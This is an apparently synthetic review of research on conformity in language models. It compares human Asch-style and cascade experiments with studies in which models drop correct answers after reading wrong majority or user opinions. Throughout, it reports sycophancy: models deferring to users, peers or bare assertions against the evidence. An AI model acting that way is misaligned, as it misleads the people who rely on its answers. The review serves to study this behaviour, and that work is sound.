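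Participants chose the list of others' guesses 34% of the time, and 88% of those who did then followed it. The 34% is more informative because choosing the list meant giving up useful information. After that, every guess was equally likely to be right, so following the others did not lower their chance of being right. When Goeree and Yariv instead paid everyone according to the group's majority decision, participants chose the list 51% of the time. Raising the stakes fivefold did not remove the effect, and participants in both versions still chose the list nearly half the time.

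Some participants had misunderstood the list. Goeree and Yariv (2014, *Appendix for "Conformity in the Lab"*) used written explanations collected afterwards to classify 28% of those paid for their own guesses as confused about some part of the design. These included the 17% who thought they would see all the earlier guesses, which would have been informative. Participants in fourth place or later who showed no confusion still chose the list 17% of the time, and 12% in the later rounds. Confusion therefore explains a good part of the result but probably not all of it.

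When other people answer at random, their agreement justifies no shift toward their answers, however many they are and however unsure the participant is. This makes an uninformative majority a clearer test than an informative one. If the others might be right 60% or 90% of the time, almost any shift can be justified by assuming a suitable accuracy. A prompt could tell a language model that six people chose their answers by tossing a coin. A model that still moved toward those answers would not be responding to them as evidence, unless it had misread the description or treated it as false. The shift could still come from the repeated text rather than a tendency to agree with people.

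### Nine models weigh a clue against advisers

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply the cascade method to language models. They tested nine models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Mistral Small 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. In each trial, the model received one private clue and then the decisions of one to three advisers, whom the prompt labelled as humans or AIs. It had to reason step by step, choose between two options and give its confidence on a scale from 50 to 100.

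The models did this in three scenarios, with 52 trials in each and three repetitions of every trial. The two options were always equally likely at the start. As a clinician, the model had to decide between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, with a symptom such as vomiting as its clue. Clues and advisers were each right 66.7% of the time. As a defence lawyer, it had to predict acquittal or conviction from a feature of the case, such as a lack of direct evidence, and clues and advisers were each right 55% of the time. As a venture capital analyst, it had to classify a start-up as a venture or a conservative investment, and they were each right 70% of the time.

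The models used the evidence. When the clue and the advisers together made one diagnosis 67% likely, the models chose it 94% of the time, and at 89% they always chose it. Their confidence rose with the strength of the evidence in all three scenarios.

To measure how much each source counted, Zhong and colleagues fitted a regression to the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each voice adds a fixed amount: 0.20 if it is right 55% of the time, 0.69 at 66.7% and 0.85 at 70%. In simplified form, the regression is

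log-odds of the first option = constant + w₁ × private clue + w₂ × human advisers + w₃ × AI advisers

with a further term for each model's general leaning. A weight of 1 means that the source counts for exactly as much as it should, and a weight above 1 means that it counts for too much. Zhong and colleagues also looked separately at trials in which the clue and the advisers cancelled out, where a rational model has no reason to prefer either side.

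| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight of private clue | Weight of human advisers | Weight of AI advisers | Sided with own clue when evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models gave advisers too much weight only in the legal scenario, and they weighted human and AI advisers equally throughout. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly use others as information, but also rely on the group in a "normative-like" way when uncertainty is high. The researchers leave open whether this reliance comes from imitating human writing or from training that rewards agreeable answers.

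### Do large weights show social pressure?

The step from "overweighted" to "normative-like" is weak. Each level of accuracy appeared in only one scenario, so the legal result could be due to the legal setting rather than the uncertainty. A model might reasonably estimate that experienced lawyers are right more often than the 55% stated in the prompt. Giving their answers extra weight would then be informational conformity, because the model would be treating them as better evidence.

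The weights also exaggerate small errors when accuracy is close to 50%. One voice with 55% accuracy should add 0.20 to the log-odds. If a model then reports 60% confidence, it has added 0.41, which gives a weight of about 2. The same five-point overstatement after a voice with 70% accuracy, from 70% to 75%, gives a weight of only 1.3. In the legal scenario, the models' average confidence was 56.7% when it should have been 55%, 61.4% when it should have been 60%, and 68.2% when it should have been 65%. The largest gap is about three percentage points.

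In absolute terms, each adviser moved the models least in the legal scenario. Multiplying the weights by the log-odds that one adviser should add gives a shift of about 0.31 in the legal scenario, 0.46 in the medical one and 0.60 in the investment one. Less accurate advisers had less influence, as informational conformity predicts, but their influence did not fall as far as it should have.

A model can also overweight agreement because it reasons badly. In Shao and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted copied reports almost three times over, even though it had nobody to please. The same test suggests that newer and stronger models may not make the arithmetic mistakes that the 2025 models made, but it did not include Zhong and colleagues' scenarios.

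None of this explains why, in the legal scenario, the private clue had about half the weight of an adviser. Both were right 55% of the time, so a habit of overstating confidence should have inflated both weights. The models also gave their own clue less weight in the balanced trials, which record choices instead of confidence, siding with it only 40% of the time. Results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, and in the other two scenarios the models favoured their own clue.

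The private clue's influence was roughly proportional to its stated accuracy, at 0.16, 0.39 and 0.72 in log-odds for the legal, medical and investment scenarios. The advisers' influence varied less, as if each adviser added about 0.2 regardless of accuracy, plus a smaller amount that depended on it. A learned tendency to agree would produce this pattern, but so would giving the stated accuracies only partial weight and treating every expert as moderately accurate. Three data points, each from a different subject, are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

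Other possible explanations have nothing to do with other people. The private clue always came before the advisers' decisions, so the models may have given more weight to whatever they read last. They may have treated circumstantial evidence as a poor reason to expect a conviction, whatever percentage came with it. Models may also generally give too little weight to what they had before new information arrives. Kawada and Kellis found that in arithmetic problems, models gave their own initial answers a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65, where 1 is rational. The weight was lower when the competing answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. A model's initial answer differs from a clue in its prompt, but the finding shows that models can give their own side too little weight even without a group opposing them.

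### Changing who holds the opinion

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used Bayes' rule differently, to study sycophancy toward a single user. They asked models how likely an outcome was when the prompt contained no one's opinion, when a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and when the user believed it would. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

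The user's opinion moved all six of the original models further than a third person's did. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was 0.62 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was about 0.07, enough to raise 50% to only 52%. The third person's opinion alone moved GPT-4o mini by 0.32, so that model responded much more to somebody holding the opinion than to that person being the user.

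This comparison comes closer to isolating normative influence than the weights in Zhong and colleagues' regression, because the opinion stays the same and only the person holding it changes. It is imperfect because a model might assume that the user knows the situation better than a stranger does. It also involves only one person's opinion, so it cannot show how a model responds to a majority.

Atwell and colleagues then checked whether the models' beliefs were consistent with each other. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before seeing a piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule uses those three answers to calculate how likely the model should consider the outcome after seeing the evidence. For example, a model might give an outcome a 50% chance, and consider the evidence 60% likely if the outcome occurs and 30%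 likely if it does not. Its estimate should then rise to 67%. If it rises to 80%, the model has overreacted by 13 points.

The models' answers were often far from Bayes' rule before anyone expressed an opinion. Their typical error ranged from about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion raised this error by at most 6 points and lowered it in two models. A departure from Bayes' rule is therefore a poor sign of social pressure unless the same model departs from it less without that pressure.

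The user's opinion generally increased a model's error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted. Much of this is arithmetic, because raising a belief moves it further from a target below it and usually closer to a target above it. The target also doesn't account for the opinion itself, so if the user's view is informative, some of the shift counted as added error is a reasonable response to it.

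Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give answers more consistent with Bayes' rule. In one version, the user's effect on the answer exceeded a third person's by 1.16 in log-odds before training and by 0.12 after. But the third person's effect rose from near zero to 0.66, so the gap shrank partly because the model now deferred to the third person too.

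## What the model knows and what the others offer

Researchers can check whether a model defers more or less when it should, even if the prompt doesn't say how accurate the others are. A model that treats the others' agreement as evidence should defer more when it is unsure of its own answer, when more people independently disagree with it, and when they give good reasons, and less when their answer is plainly wrong.

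Models mostly behave this way, but a model that simply tends to agree would behave much the same. Suppose training has given a model a fixed bias that adds 2 to the log-odds of a group's answer, regardless of who is in the group. This multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4. On a question with two options, the bias overturns any answer in which the model has less than 88% confidence and leaves more confident answers unchanged. The model would therefore switch to the group's answer on hard questions and keep its own on easy ones, without taking anyone's reliability into account.

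| Change in the situation | If agreement serves as evidence | If the model has a habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The model is less sure of its answer | More conformity | More conformity |
| More people disagree with it | More, if their errors are independent | Probably more, independent or not |
| The others have good reasons or better information | More conformity | No change |
| Their answer is plainly wrong | Less conformity | Less conformity |

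### Hard questions

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how uncertainty affects conformity in four small models. The model answered last, after up to nine participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Its initial confidence was the probability it had given to the answer it chose when alone. On MMLU questions, this confidence was clearly higher when the model never followed the group, whatever the group's size, than when it followed at least once. They found the same pattern on open-ended factual questions.

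Difficulty has a similar effect. In Llama 3 8B, conformity was higher in the MMLU subjects where the model was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 when they averaged each subject over their 23 models. Averages over many questions and models correlate more strongly than single answers would, so this figure doesn't mean that accuracy almost fully determines when a model switches. Between models, conformity's correlation with accuracy was −0.64, and the number of parameters a model uses for each answer made no difference.

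A unanimous wrong group also reversed 54.8% of correct answers on GPQA, a set of 427 hard science questions. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A model guessing among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong. These models got 63% of the questions wrong, so lucky guesses could account for up to 21% of all their answers, which is more than half of the correct ones. It is sensible for a model to drop a guess because four others disagree.

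To exclude guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a single wrong assistant had not changed. Four wrong assistants still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. This shows that conformity isn't limited to guesses. However, the filter also removes the answers most easily influenced for any other reason, so the true rate for things a model knows could be higher.

None of this separates evidence from habit, because the fixed push described above would produce the same correlations.

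### More voices, and voices with a record

Hussain and Nielbo also varied how many assistants were wrong and how those assistants presented their answer. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that were changed to the wrong answer.

| What the other assistants said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
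| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models conformed more to four assistants than to one, as both the informational and normative accounts predict. The prompts didn't specify whether the assistants had worked separately, a detail that would distinguish the two accounts.

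In an earlier experiment on models from 2024 and before, Weng and colleagues gave the other agents a history. In the "trust" version, six agents answered several questions correctly and then agreed on a wrong answer. Llama 3 70B abandoned 44.4% of its correct answers, compared with 14.7% when the six had no history. The rate also rose for GPT-4o, from 24.4% to 37.9%, but it barely changed for Qwen2 72B and fell for Gemma 2 27B, from 39.7% to 28.4%. A good record makes the group's answer better evidence, so the rises fit the informational account. But the prompts never confirmed who had been right, so each model had to assess the record itself. A longer shared history could also strengthen a habit of going along with the group.

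Weng and colleagues' best-known result on the size of the majority comes from a "doubt" version, in which the six agents were wrong at first and then agreed on the right answer. Llama 3 70B abandoned 69.9% of its correct answers when all six behaved this way, and 32.6% when three of them did and the other three did the reverse. When all six agreed, they were giving the model's own correct answer, so a model that dropped it was moving away from the group. That looks more like distrust than conformity, although Weng and colleagues interpret the result as peer pressure growing with the majority. The distrust may even be reasonable, since the agents' record of wrong answers is evidence against their next one.

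### Reasons and certainty

Good reasons should help distinguish informational from normative conformity, because they make an answer more credible without making it more awkward to disagree. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, adding a reason raised conformity by 2.1 percentage points on MMLU and 3.2 on SimpleQA, and made almost no difference on GPQA. They conclude that models read a stated reason as evidence. However, the reason was always the same sentence, "It aligns with the standard interpretation," which could accompany any answer to any question. At most, it implies that experts agree. A better test would compare a sound argument with an irrelevant one of the same length.

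More surprisingly, conformity fell when all four assistants said they were absolutely certain, by 4.2 points on MMLU and 12.7 on SimpleQA. It fell in at least 21 of the 23 models on each dataset. Insistent people are usually harder to contradict, so this is some evidence against social pressure as the explanation. The drop fits the informational account only if the models took the insistence as a sign of unreliability, which is how Hussain and Nielbo interpret it.

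Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in their four older models, which conformed more when the others used confident phrases such as "Sure thing". Hesitant phrases lowered conformity in two of the models and raised it in the other two. The studies used different models and wording, so it isn't clear which changed the result. Tone is also a poor measure of reliability, because a confident speaker may be well informed or overconfident.

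In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, conformity rose in five of the six models when the prompt said that the others had extra information about the room. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, barely conformed in any version. If the models had only a fixed habit of agreeing, that sentence in the prompt would not have raised conformity. This result is therefore better evidence for informational conformity than any of the results on difficulty, though the vote was a matter of taste with no correct answer.

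### Why models follow right and wrong groups alike

Hussain and Nielbo scored every model on *resistance*, the share of correct answers it keeps when a unanimous group is wrong, and *receptivity*, the share of wrong answers it corrects when a unanimous group is right. Without special instructions, the models adopted a right group's answer in 59.1% of cases on MMLU and 95.1% on SimpleQA, compared with 22.8% and 71.0% for a wrong group. They followed right groups more often on both benchmarks, but on SimpleQA, where they know little, they also followed wrong groups in most cases.

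Instructions to be more independent didn't make models more selective. Telling a model that it was a confident, independent expert raised its resistance on MMLU by 4.5 points but cut its receptivity by 9.5 points. Hussain and Nielbo then tried to improve both by telling the model to change its answer only if it could identify a specific reason why the others were right. Resistance rose by 4.9 points, but receptivity fell by 10.7. Across all the instructions that required an immediate answer, receptivity fell as resistance rose, and the results lay close to a single line.

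A model can hardly do better without new information. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a switch does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so a model could block only the harmful switches if it could identify which of its first answers were right. Hu tested how often the model's own signals, such as its stated confidence, ranked a randomly chosen right first answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50%, and six model families scored between 64% and 89%. In some models, Hu also altered the internal signal most closely tied to being correct. This changed how often the models switched, but harmful and helpful switches rose and fell together.

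The design of the experiments makes conformity look more harmful than it might be in practice. Suppose a model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. The experimenter then shows it a group that answers wrongly on those 60 and correctly on the other 40. If the model always follows the group, its score falls from 60 to 40. But if the group were right 75% of the time regardless of the model's own answer, always following it would raise the score from 60 to 75. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes these two situations, so a model with limited self-knowledge can yield indiscriminately because that is a sensible policy, without any pressure to agree.

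Hussain and Nielbo improved both scores with one method, asking models to work through the question step by step before answering. In 20 MMLU subjects where a model can often derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. A derivation helps because it gives the model evidence that didn't come from the group. Neither score changed much in the subjects that rely on recall. On GPQA, where the models' derivations often fail, resistance rose by 4.7 points but receptivity fell by 10.0. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, although an independent rater using only their written rule sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

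Qu and colleagues seem to have found the reverse of Hussain and Nielbo's pattern. Their models corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when the group was unanimously right, but abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when it was unanimously wrong. They report that, compared with a mixed group, unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of helpful changes by only 18.8.

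The mixed group, however, already favored the right answer, which led each of its rivals by three votes to one because the wrong members disagreed with one another. Replacing this group with a unanimous wrong one changes that lead by eight votes, while replacing it with a unanimous right one changes it by only four. Part of the difference between 47.3 and 18.8 therefore comes from the choice of baseline.

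The remaining gap, between 62.9% and 51.5%, is harder to explain, because a model should hold its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones. Qu and colleagues suggest that the questions the models got wrong were harder, and that the peers gave no reasons. But a model can copy an answer letter without skill or reasons. The models may have held some wrong answers confidently, especially as one of the seven datasets tests common misconceptions. The models also differed widely from the average. Qwen2.5 7B gave way to both kinds of group more than 95% of the time, whereas Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its correct answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

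### Words the model might have chosen anyway

The informational account also predicts that models should rarely adopt a plainly wrong answer. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026), Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested something close to this on six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. In one sentence, Anna has studied for weeks but can't shake the feeling of ______ when she sees trigonometry problems. GPT-6 Sol usually answered "dread".

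Another model then supplied three words that the tested model had never written, each a different distance in meaning from its favourite word. When the favourite was "dread", the three words were "anxiety", "unease" and "excitement". The tested model chose from four options 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the less favoured word of a pair.

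After ten others had chosen a word, the models chose it an average of 49 percentage points more often if it was one they sometimes wrote themselves. The increase was 30 points for near alternatives, 24 for medium ones and zero for distant ones. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when alone, but it did so 68 times in 100 after ten others had. It never chose "excitement", whether alone or after the group.

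Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use the label "informational" for the model's own words because the group may settle the model's uncertainty between plausible answers. They say that "informational" and "normative" are only labels here and don't imply that a model feels pressure. Even as labels, they are misleading, because the size of the shift doesn't show why a model changed its answer. "Anxiety" fits Anna's sentence about as well as "dread", so a model could adopt it because ten people prefer it or because the model tends to agree with others.

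A single kind of influence could also produce this ordering. Adding 2 to a word's log-odds would raise its probability from 30% to 76%, a gain of 46 points, but would raise a 1% probability only to 7% and a 0.1% probability to less than 1%. Another of the study's comparisons also suggests a single kind of influence. When the model had to choose between a near and a medium word, neither of which it had written, the group shifted its choice by 43 points. This is a normative setting by the study's definition, yet the shift is almost as large as the 49 points in the informational setting.

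The models never adopted the distant words, which rules out the extreme possibility that they follow any group to any answer. This is also evidence against the idea that repeating an answer is enough, since ten repetitions of "excitement" had no effect. But many of the distant words were near-opposites that made the sentence nonsensical, such as "full" for a gallery that was almost empty *even though* entry was free, so a model with a moderate tendency to agree would reject them too.

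The shift hardly changed between five and ten participants, which Rajasekaran and Vasileiou say contradicts the intuition that conformity should grow with group size. This result can still be consistent with the informational account. If the participants' errors have a correlation of 0.3, five participants provide as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and ten provide only as much as 2.7. One model chose "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time when alone, but almost never after ten others had chosen "deserted". Neither the informational nor the normative account explains why.

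### One ally

A single ally greatly reduced errors in Asch's experiments. Two obvious explanations are that the ally gave participants evidence that they were seeing correctly, and that the ally made dissent safer because participants no longer stood out alone.

The psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine tried to separate these effects in *Consensus and Conformity* (1969). They compared an ally who gave the participant's own answer with a dissenter whose answer was more extreme than the majority's. The extreme dissenter broke the group's unanimity but did not support the participant's answer. If only breaking unanimity mattered, both should have reduced conformity equally. The ally reduced conformity on every type of question. The extreme dissenter reduced it on judgments of what people saw but not on opinions.

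This difference might reflect the two kinds of influence. On a visual question, even a badly mistaken dissenter can make the majority less convincing as evidence, whereas on a matter of opinion participants may need someone who shares their view. *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence* reports a more direct test, in which female students faced either normative or informational pressure. The extreme dissenter again reduced conformity only on visual questions, but the kind of pressure did not significantly change how the two dissenters compared. So comparing visual questions with opinions is probably a poor way to separate informational from normative influence.

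According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Conformity*, Allen and Levine also tried a dissenter who wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines very well, and conformity still fell. His answer should have added little information, which suggests that having an ally matters in itself, at least for people.

A third explanation is that an ally stops the group from changing what the question seems to mean. In *Impacto del consenso de grupo y el apoyo social en el significado*, a Spanish translation of a 1980 paper, Allen and Wilder (1982) showed students a group's unpopular opinions and asked only what certain phrases meant. One statement was about never going out of one's way to help someone if it meant giving up some pleasure. Students could take "going out of my way" to mean anything from putting up with some bother to risking one's life. On a scale where higher numbers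 meant more unusual readings, their readings scored 30.4 after they saw a unanimous group, 24.9 when they saw no group, and 24.2 when one member disagreed with the rest. In a later experiment, people who saw the unusual readings moved toward the group's opinion. Some people who appear to conform may therefore be answering a slightly different question.

Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that an ally helps language models resist conformity by providing evidence for the right answer. When one of the four assistants gave the right answer, conformity fell by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. Breaking the unanimity had almost no effect by itself. When that assistant instead gave a different wrong answer, the share of correct answers the models kept rose by only 1.5 points on MMLU, which could be chance, and by 0.1 on SimpleQA. Three assistants backed the majority's answer in both versions,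 so the difference comes from what the fourth one said.

Results for older models are less consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that a dissenter with a different wrong answer clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but had less effect in Mistral and Qwen2. Weng and colleagues report that one dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate in the trust version from about 30% to 39.9%.

A correct ally also adds another mention of the right answer to the prompt, which could partly explain Hussain and Nielbo's result. A version of the thick-glasses test would help, in which the prompt would describe the fourth assistant as picking its answer at random and happening to agree with the model. Its vote would carry no information about the question, so any fall in conformity would have to come from the broken unanimity or the extra mention of the right answer.

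## Repeated answers with no speaker

A prompt that claims a consensus mentions people who hold an answer and also includes the answer itself, so a model that switches to that answer may have responded to the people or to the text. Adding more people doesn't separate the two effects, because each person adds another copy of the answer.

Hu and Qu separated the two with a *no-source condition*, which inserts the same asserted answer without attributing it to any person or group. The models they tested gave up two thirds of their correct answers under this condition, more than when numbered people gave the same wrong answer.

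### Removing the people

Hu and Qu tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all open-weight, which means anyone can download them. Three were different sizes of Qwen2.5, and the others were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from seven datasets covering science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and reasoning puzzles.

They followed the usual two-step procedure, but recorded the probability of each option letter instead of a written reply and counted the most probable letter as the answer. Before the second reading, they left the initial answer in the conversation and added six lines asserting whichever wrong option the model had ranked highest. Only the framing of the six lines varied.

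| Text before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B" six times, with no source | 66.5% |
| The same line from Person 1 to Person 6 | 57.4% |
| Six named people giving their views, such as Alice, who is "fairly sure" | 66.8% |
| The same line from six experts on a panel of professors | 79.4% |

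Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the loss in four models and raised it in two, a difference the averages hide. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5 7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%. The loss rose from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.0% to 48.5% in Gemma 2 9B.

Unattributed lines that asserted the right answer also led the models to correct 63.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 7.6% when the models were asked to double-check. Oddly, the same lines led the models to drop 25.7% of the answers they already had right, even though the lines agreed with those answers.

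Some of the loss therefore seems to come from having strange text in the prompt. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found a similar effect in five models without instruction tuning. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for Berlin, although the added sentence contains no other capital. If 25.7% is the right baseline for Hu and Qu's test, the wrong answer itself accounts for about 41 points of the loss instead of 56.

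### From "no speaker" to "evidence"

Hu and Qu argue that if the models switched because people disagreed with them, removing the people should have brought the loss down to roughly the level of a plain re-ask. It stayed far above that level, so most of the switching in these prompts doesn't require a named speaker. The people in an ordinary prompt may still have an effect. They and the printed answer might each be enough to make the model switch, in which case removing either one would make little difference.

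The argument also assumes that the no-source lines have no speaker. Hu and Qu call these lines "speaker-free" because they name nobody, but a model may still read a bare assertion as somebody's claim. The most likely author of "The answer is B" is the user who sent the prompt, and a model that has learned to agree with users might adopt the answer for that reason. When Hu and Qu asked the models to justify their no-source switches, 95.0% of the replies gave reasons to do with the question, and only 2.9% mentioned other people or a consensus. This is weak evidence against the idea that the models inferred a speaker, since models' explanations are a poor guide to why they switched.

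Hu and Qu then suggest that models treat the asserted answer as evidence, and that naming a source changes how much weight they give it. This would make most of the effect informational. Their best support is a smaller test of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets. They put a short source label in front of the same six lines. The models lost 97.0% of their correct answers with no label, 91.5% when the source was a person and 98.9% when it was a retrieved reference. They lost 52.0% when the label called the text an unrelated random string. The assertions were identical, so the models must have responded to how the prompt described them.

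Even if nobody is there to please, however, it doesn't follow that the model is weighing evidence.

### Copying and anchoring

A model might also repeat an answer simply because it has just read it, which is *copying*. Language models learn from writing in which words and phrases recur, so including an answer in the prompt can make a model more likely to give it, regardless of the text's value as evidence. *Anchoring* is a related possibility. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a human bias in which an arbitrary initial value pulls later estimates toward it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that numerical anchors mostly had this effect on six open models too, though its size varied widely. Option letters aren't quantities, so anchoring is only an analogy here.

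Calling the lines a random string reduced the loss to 52.0%, whereas the same two models lost 7.5% of their correct answers when they were simply asked again on the same datasets. About half of the effect therefore survived a label that denied the text any relevance. This suggests that the models weren't only copying, since the label would then have made no difference, or only weighing evidence, since a random string should then have had almost no effect. One could reply that the models were right to ignore the label, because six copies of "The answer is B" plainly aren't random.

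That reply doesn't work for a cue that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. A user said, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong," and then named an option. Taken literally, the remark is a reason to avoid that option, but Gemma 2 2B chose it on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the cue. Gupta and colleagues also found that, in three larger models, the same few internal components carried much of the effect of four different cues. Two of those cues, a user's suggestion and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, have little in common as evidence. The components mattered much less outside multiple-choice questions.

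The models' high initial confidence also makes it harder to explain their switches as a response to evidence. Hu and Qu's six no-source lines overturned between 52% and 70% of the correct answers that the models had given a probability above 99%. To justify such a switch, the lines would have to multiply the odds of the wrong answer by more than 99. Six sources with independent errors could do this if each was right about 68% of the time, but a single source would have to be right 99% of the time, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the six identical lines come from six sources. However, the models' probabilities may overstate how sure they are, which would make the switches less unreasonable.

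Hu and Qu's other controls are less decisive:

- **Paraphrase.** Wording each of the six lines differently left the loss at 65.9%, so the models weren't responding to one repeated sentence. But every version still contained the option letter, which the models could have copied.
- **Hidden options.** When two models had to answer without seeing any options, they lost 75.4% of their correct answers. The effect therefore doesn't depend on option letters. However, these models lost almost half of their correct answers on a plain re-ask, so the asserted answer added only 26.5 points.
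- **An invalid option.** Asserting option E when the question had only A to D reduced the loss to 15.2%. This looks like strong evidence against copying, but Hu and Qu compared only the probabilities of the valid letters. If a model was about to copy E, they would have recorded its favourite among A to D.
- **Other containers.** Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference produced a loss of 80.4%, an unknown webpage 74.8% and a corrupted log 67.7%. The order is what one would expect if models weigh evidence, but a corrupted log should hardly be persuasive at all.

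The most plausible explanation for these small models is a mixture of informational conformity and copying. Part of the effect changes with how trustworthy the text appears, which makes it informational. Another part persists when the text is worthless, which copying explains better. Copying also has limits. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, ten participants who chose "excitement" never swayed a model that preferred "dread".

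### One line repeated, or several people

If copying depends on the amount of repetition, six lines should persuade a model more than one. Hu and Qu tested this on the same two models. They compared repeating one unattributed line several times with having the same number of named speakers each give the answer once.

| Correct answers lost after | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
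| One unattributed line, repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single line swayed the models most, so "repetition" is a misleading name for the effect. Hu and Qu suspect that one line reads as a concise hint, while many identical lines begin to look like tampering. The evidence account can also explain why one unattributed line was much more effective than one named speaker, because "The answer is B" resembles an answer key, whereas a named person's answer is only an opinion. It is harder to explain on this account why six people were less persuasive than three.

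Small changes to the prompt also seem to matter a great deal. With six unattributed lines, the models lost 74.7% of their correct answers here but 97.0% in the test with source labels, although the models and datasets were the same. That 22.3-point gap is wider than the 12.9 points by which the expert panel exceeded the no-source condition in the main experiment.

Repetition did matter in a different setting. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organizations, so the models couldn't know the answer. The models generally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. When two users each supplied a copy of the same table, the models' preference moved by an average of 33.9 percentage points toward the users' version. The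 shift was 30.0 points when one user supplied both copies, and only 6.2 when the prompt printed the table once and credited it to both users.

The second copy from the same user contained no new information, so it gave the models no evidence to justify the 30-point shift. Telling the models that simple repetition shouldn't influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preference for the government. Repetition may have mattered more here than in Hu and Qu's test because each prompt also contained a competing table and the models had no prior answer of their own.

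Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory-truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more true because they have seen it before, sometimes even when they know it is false. The effect is usually explained by familiar statements being easier to process, according to Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák's *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026). When they repeated a claim in a simulated news feed, its truth rating rose by about one point out of seven in two small models and barely rose in a third, with no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano.

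### Where the wrong answer appears

Copying would also be more plausible if a wrong answer misled the model most when it came immediately before the model's reply. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested this on 300 questions that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, reliably answered correctly. Ni inserted a note from a session organiser or another participant, such as "The answer is B," and varied its place in the prompt. These notes had a speaker, so the experiment did not test answers with no source.

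The model made errors on 0.9% of questions without a note, 21.7% when the note came after the options, and 10.9% when it came in the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions. Most of the difference between the two placements was due to the note's position relative to the question, rather than to any greater trust in users than in developers. The system message comes before the question, and when Ni moved the note from the end of the system message to the start of the user's message, still ahead of the question, errors rose by only 3.4 points.

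Adding a persuasive false argument to the note reversed the pattern. The model then erred on 67.2% of questions when the note came just before the question, compared with 40.4% when it came after the options. Copying the latest text can't explain this. When Ni repeated the experiment with independently written prompts, the argument was again much more harmful before the question. With the bare note, however, the model erred on 12.5% of questions when the note came before the question and 15.0% when it came after the options, a small difference that only weakly supports copying.

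The model's own earlier answer made more difference. On questions the model got right only some of the time, a bare wrong note overturned 27.6% of its correct answers. When Ni put the model's earlier reasoning and answer before the note, this fell to 1.9%. It was 1.0% when the same text was presented as another participant's solution, so the model wasn't simply standing by its own words. The earlier text also made mistakes harder to correct. A bare correct note fixed 80.2% of wrong answers on its own, but only 23.3% when the model's wrong reasoning was in the prompt.

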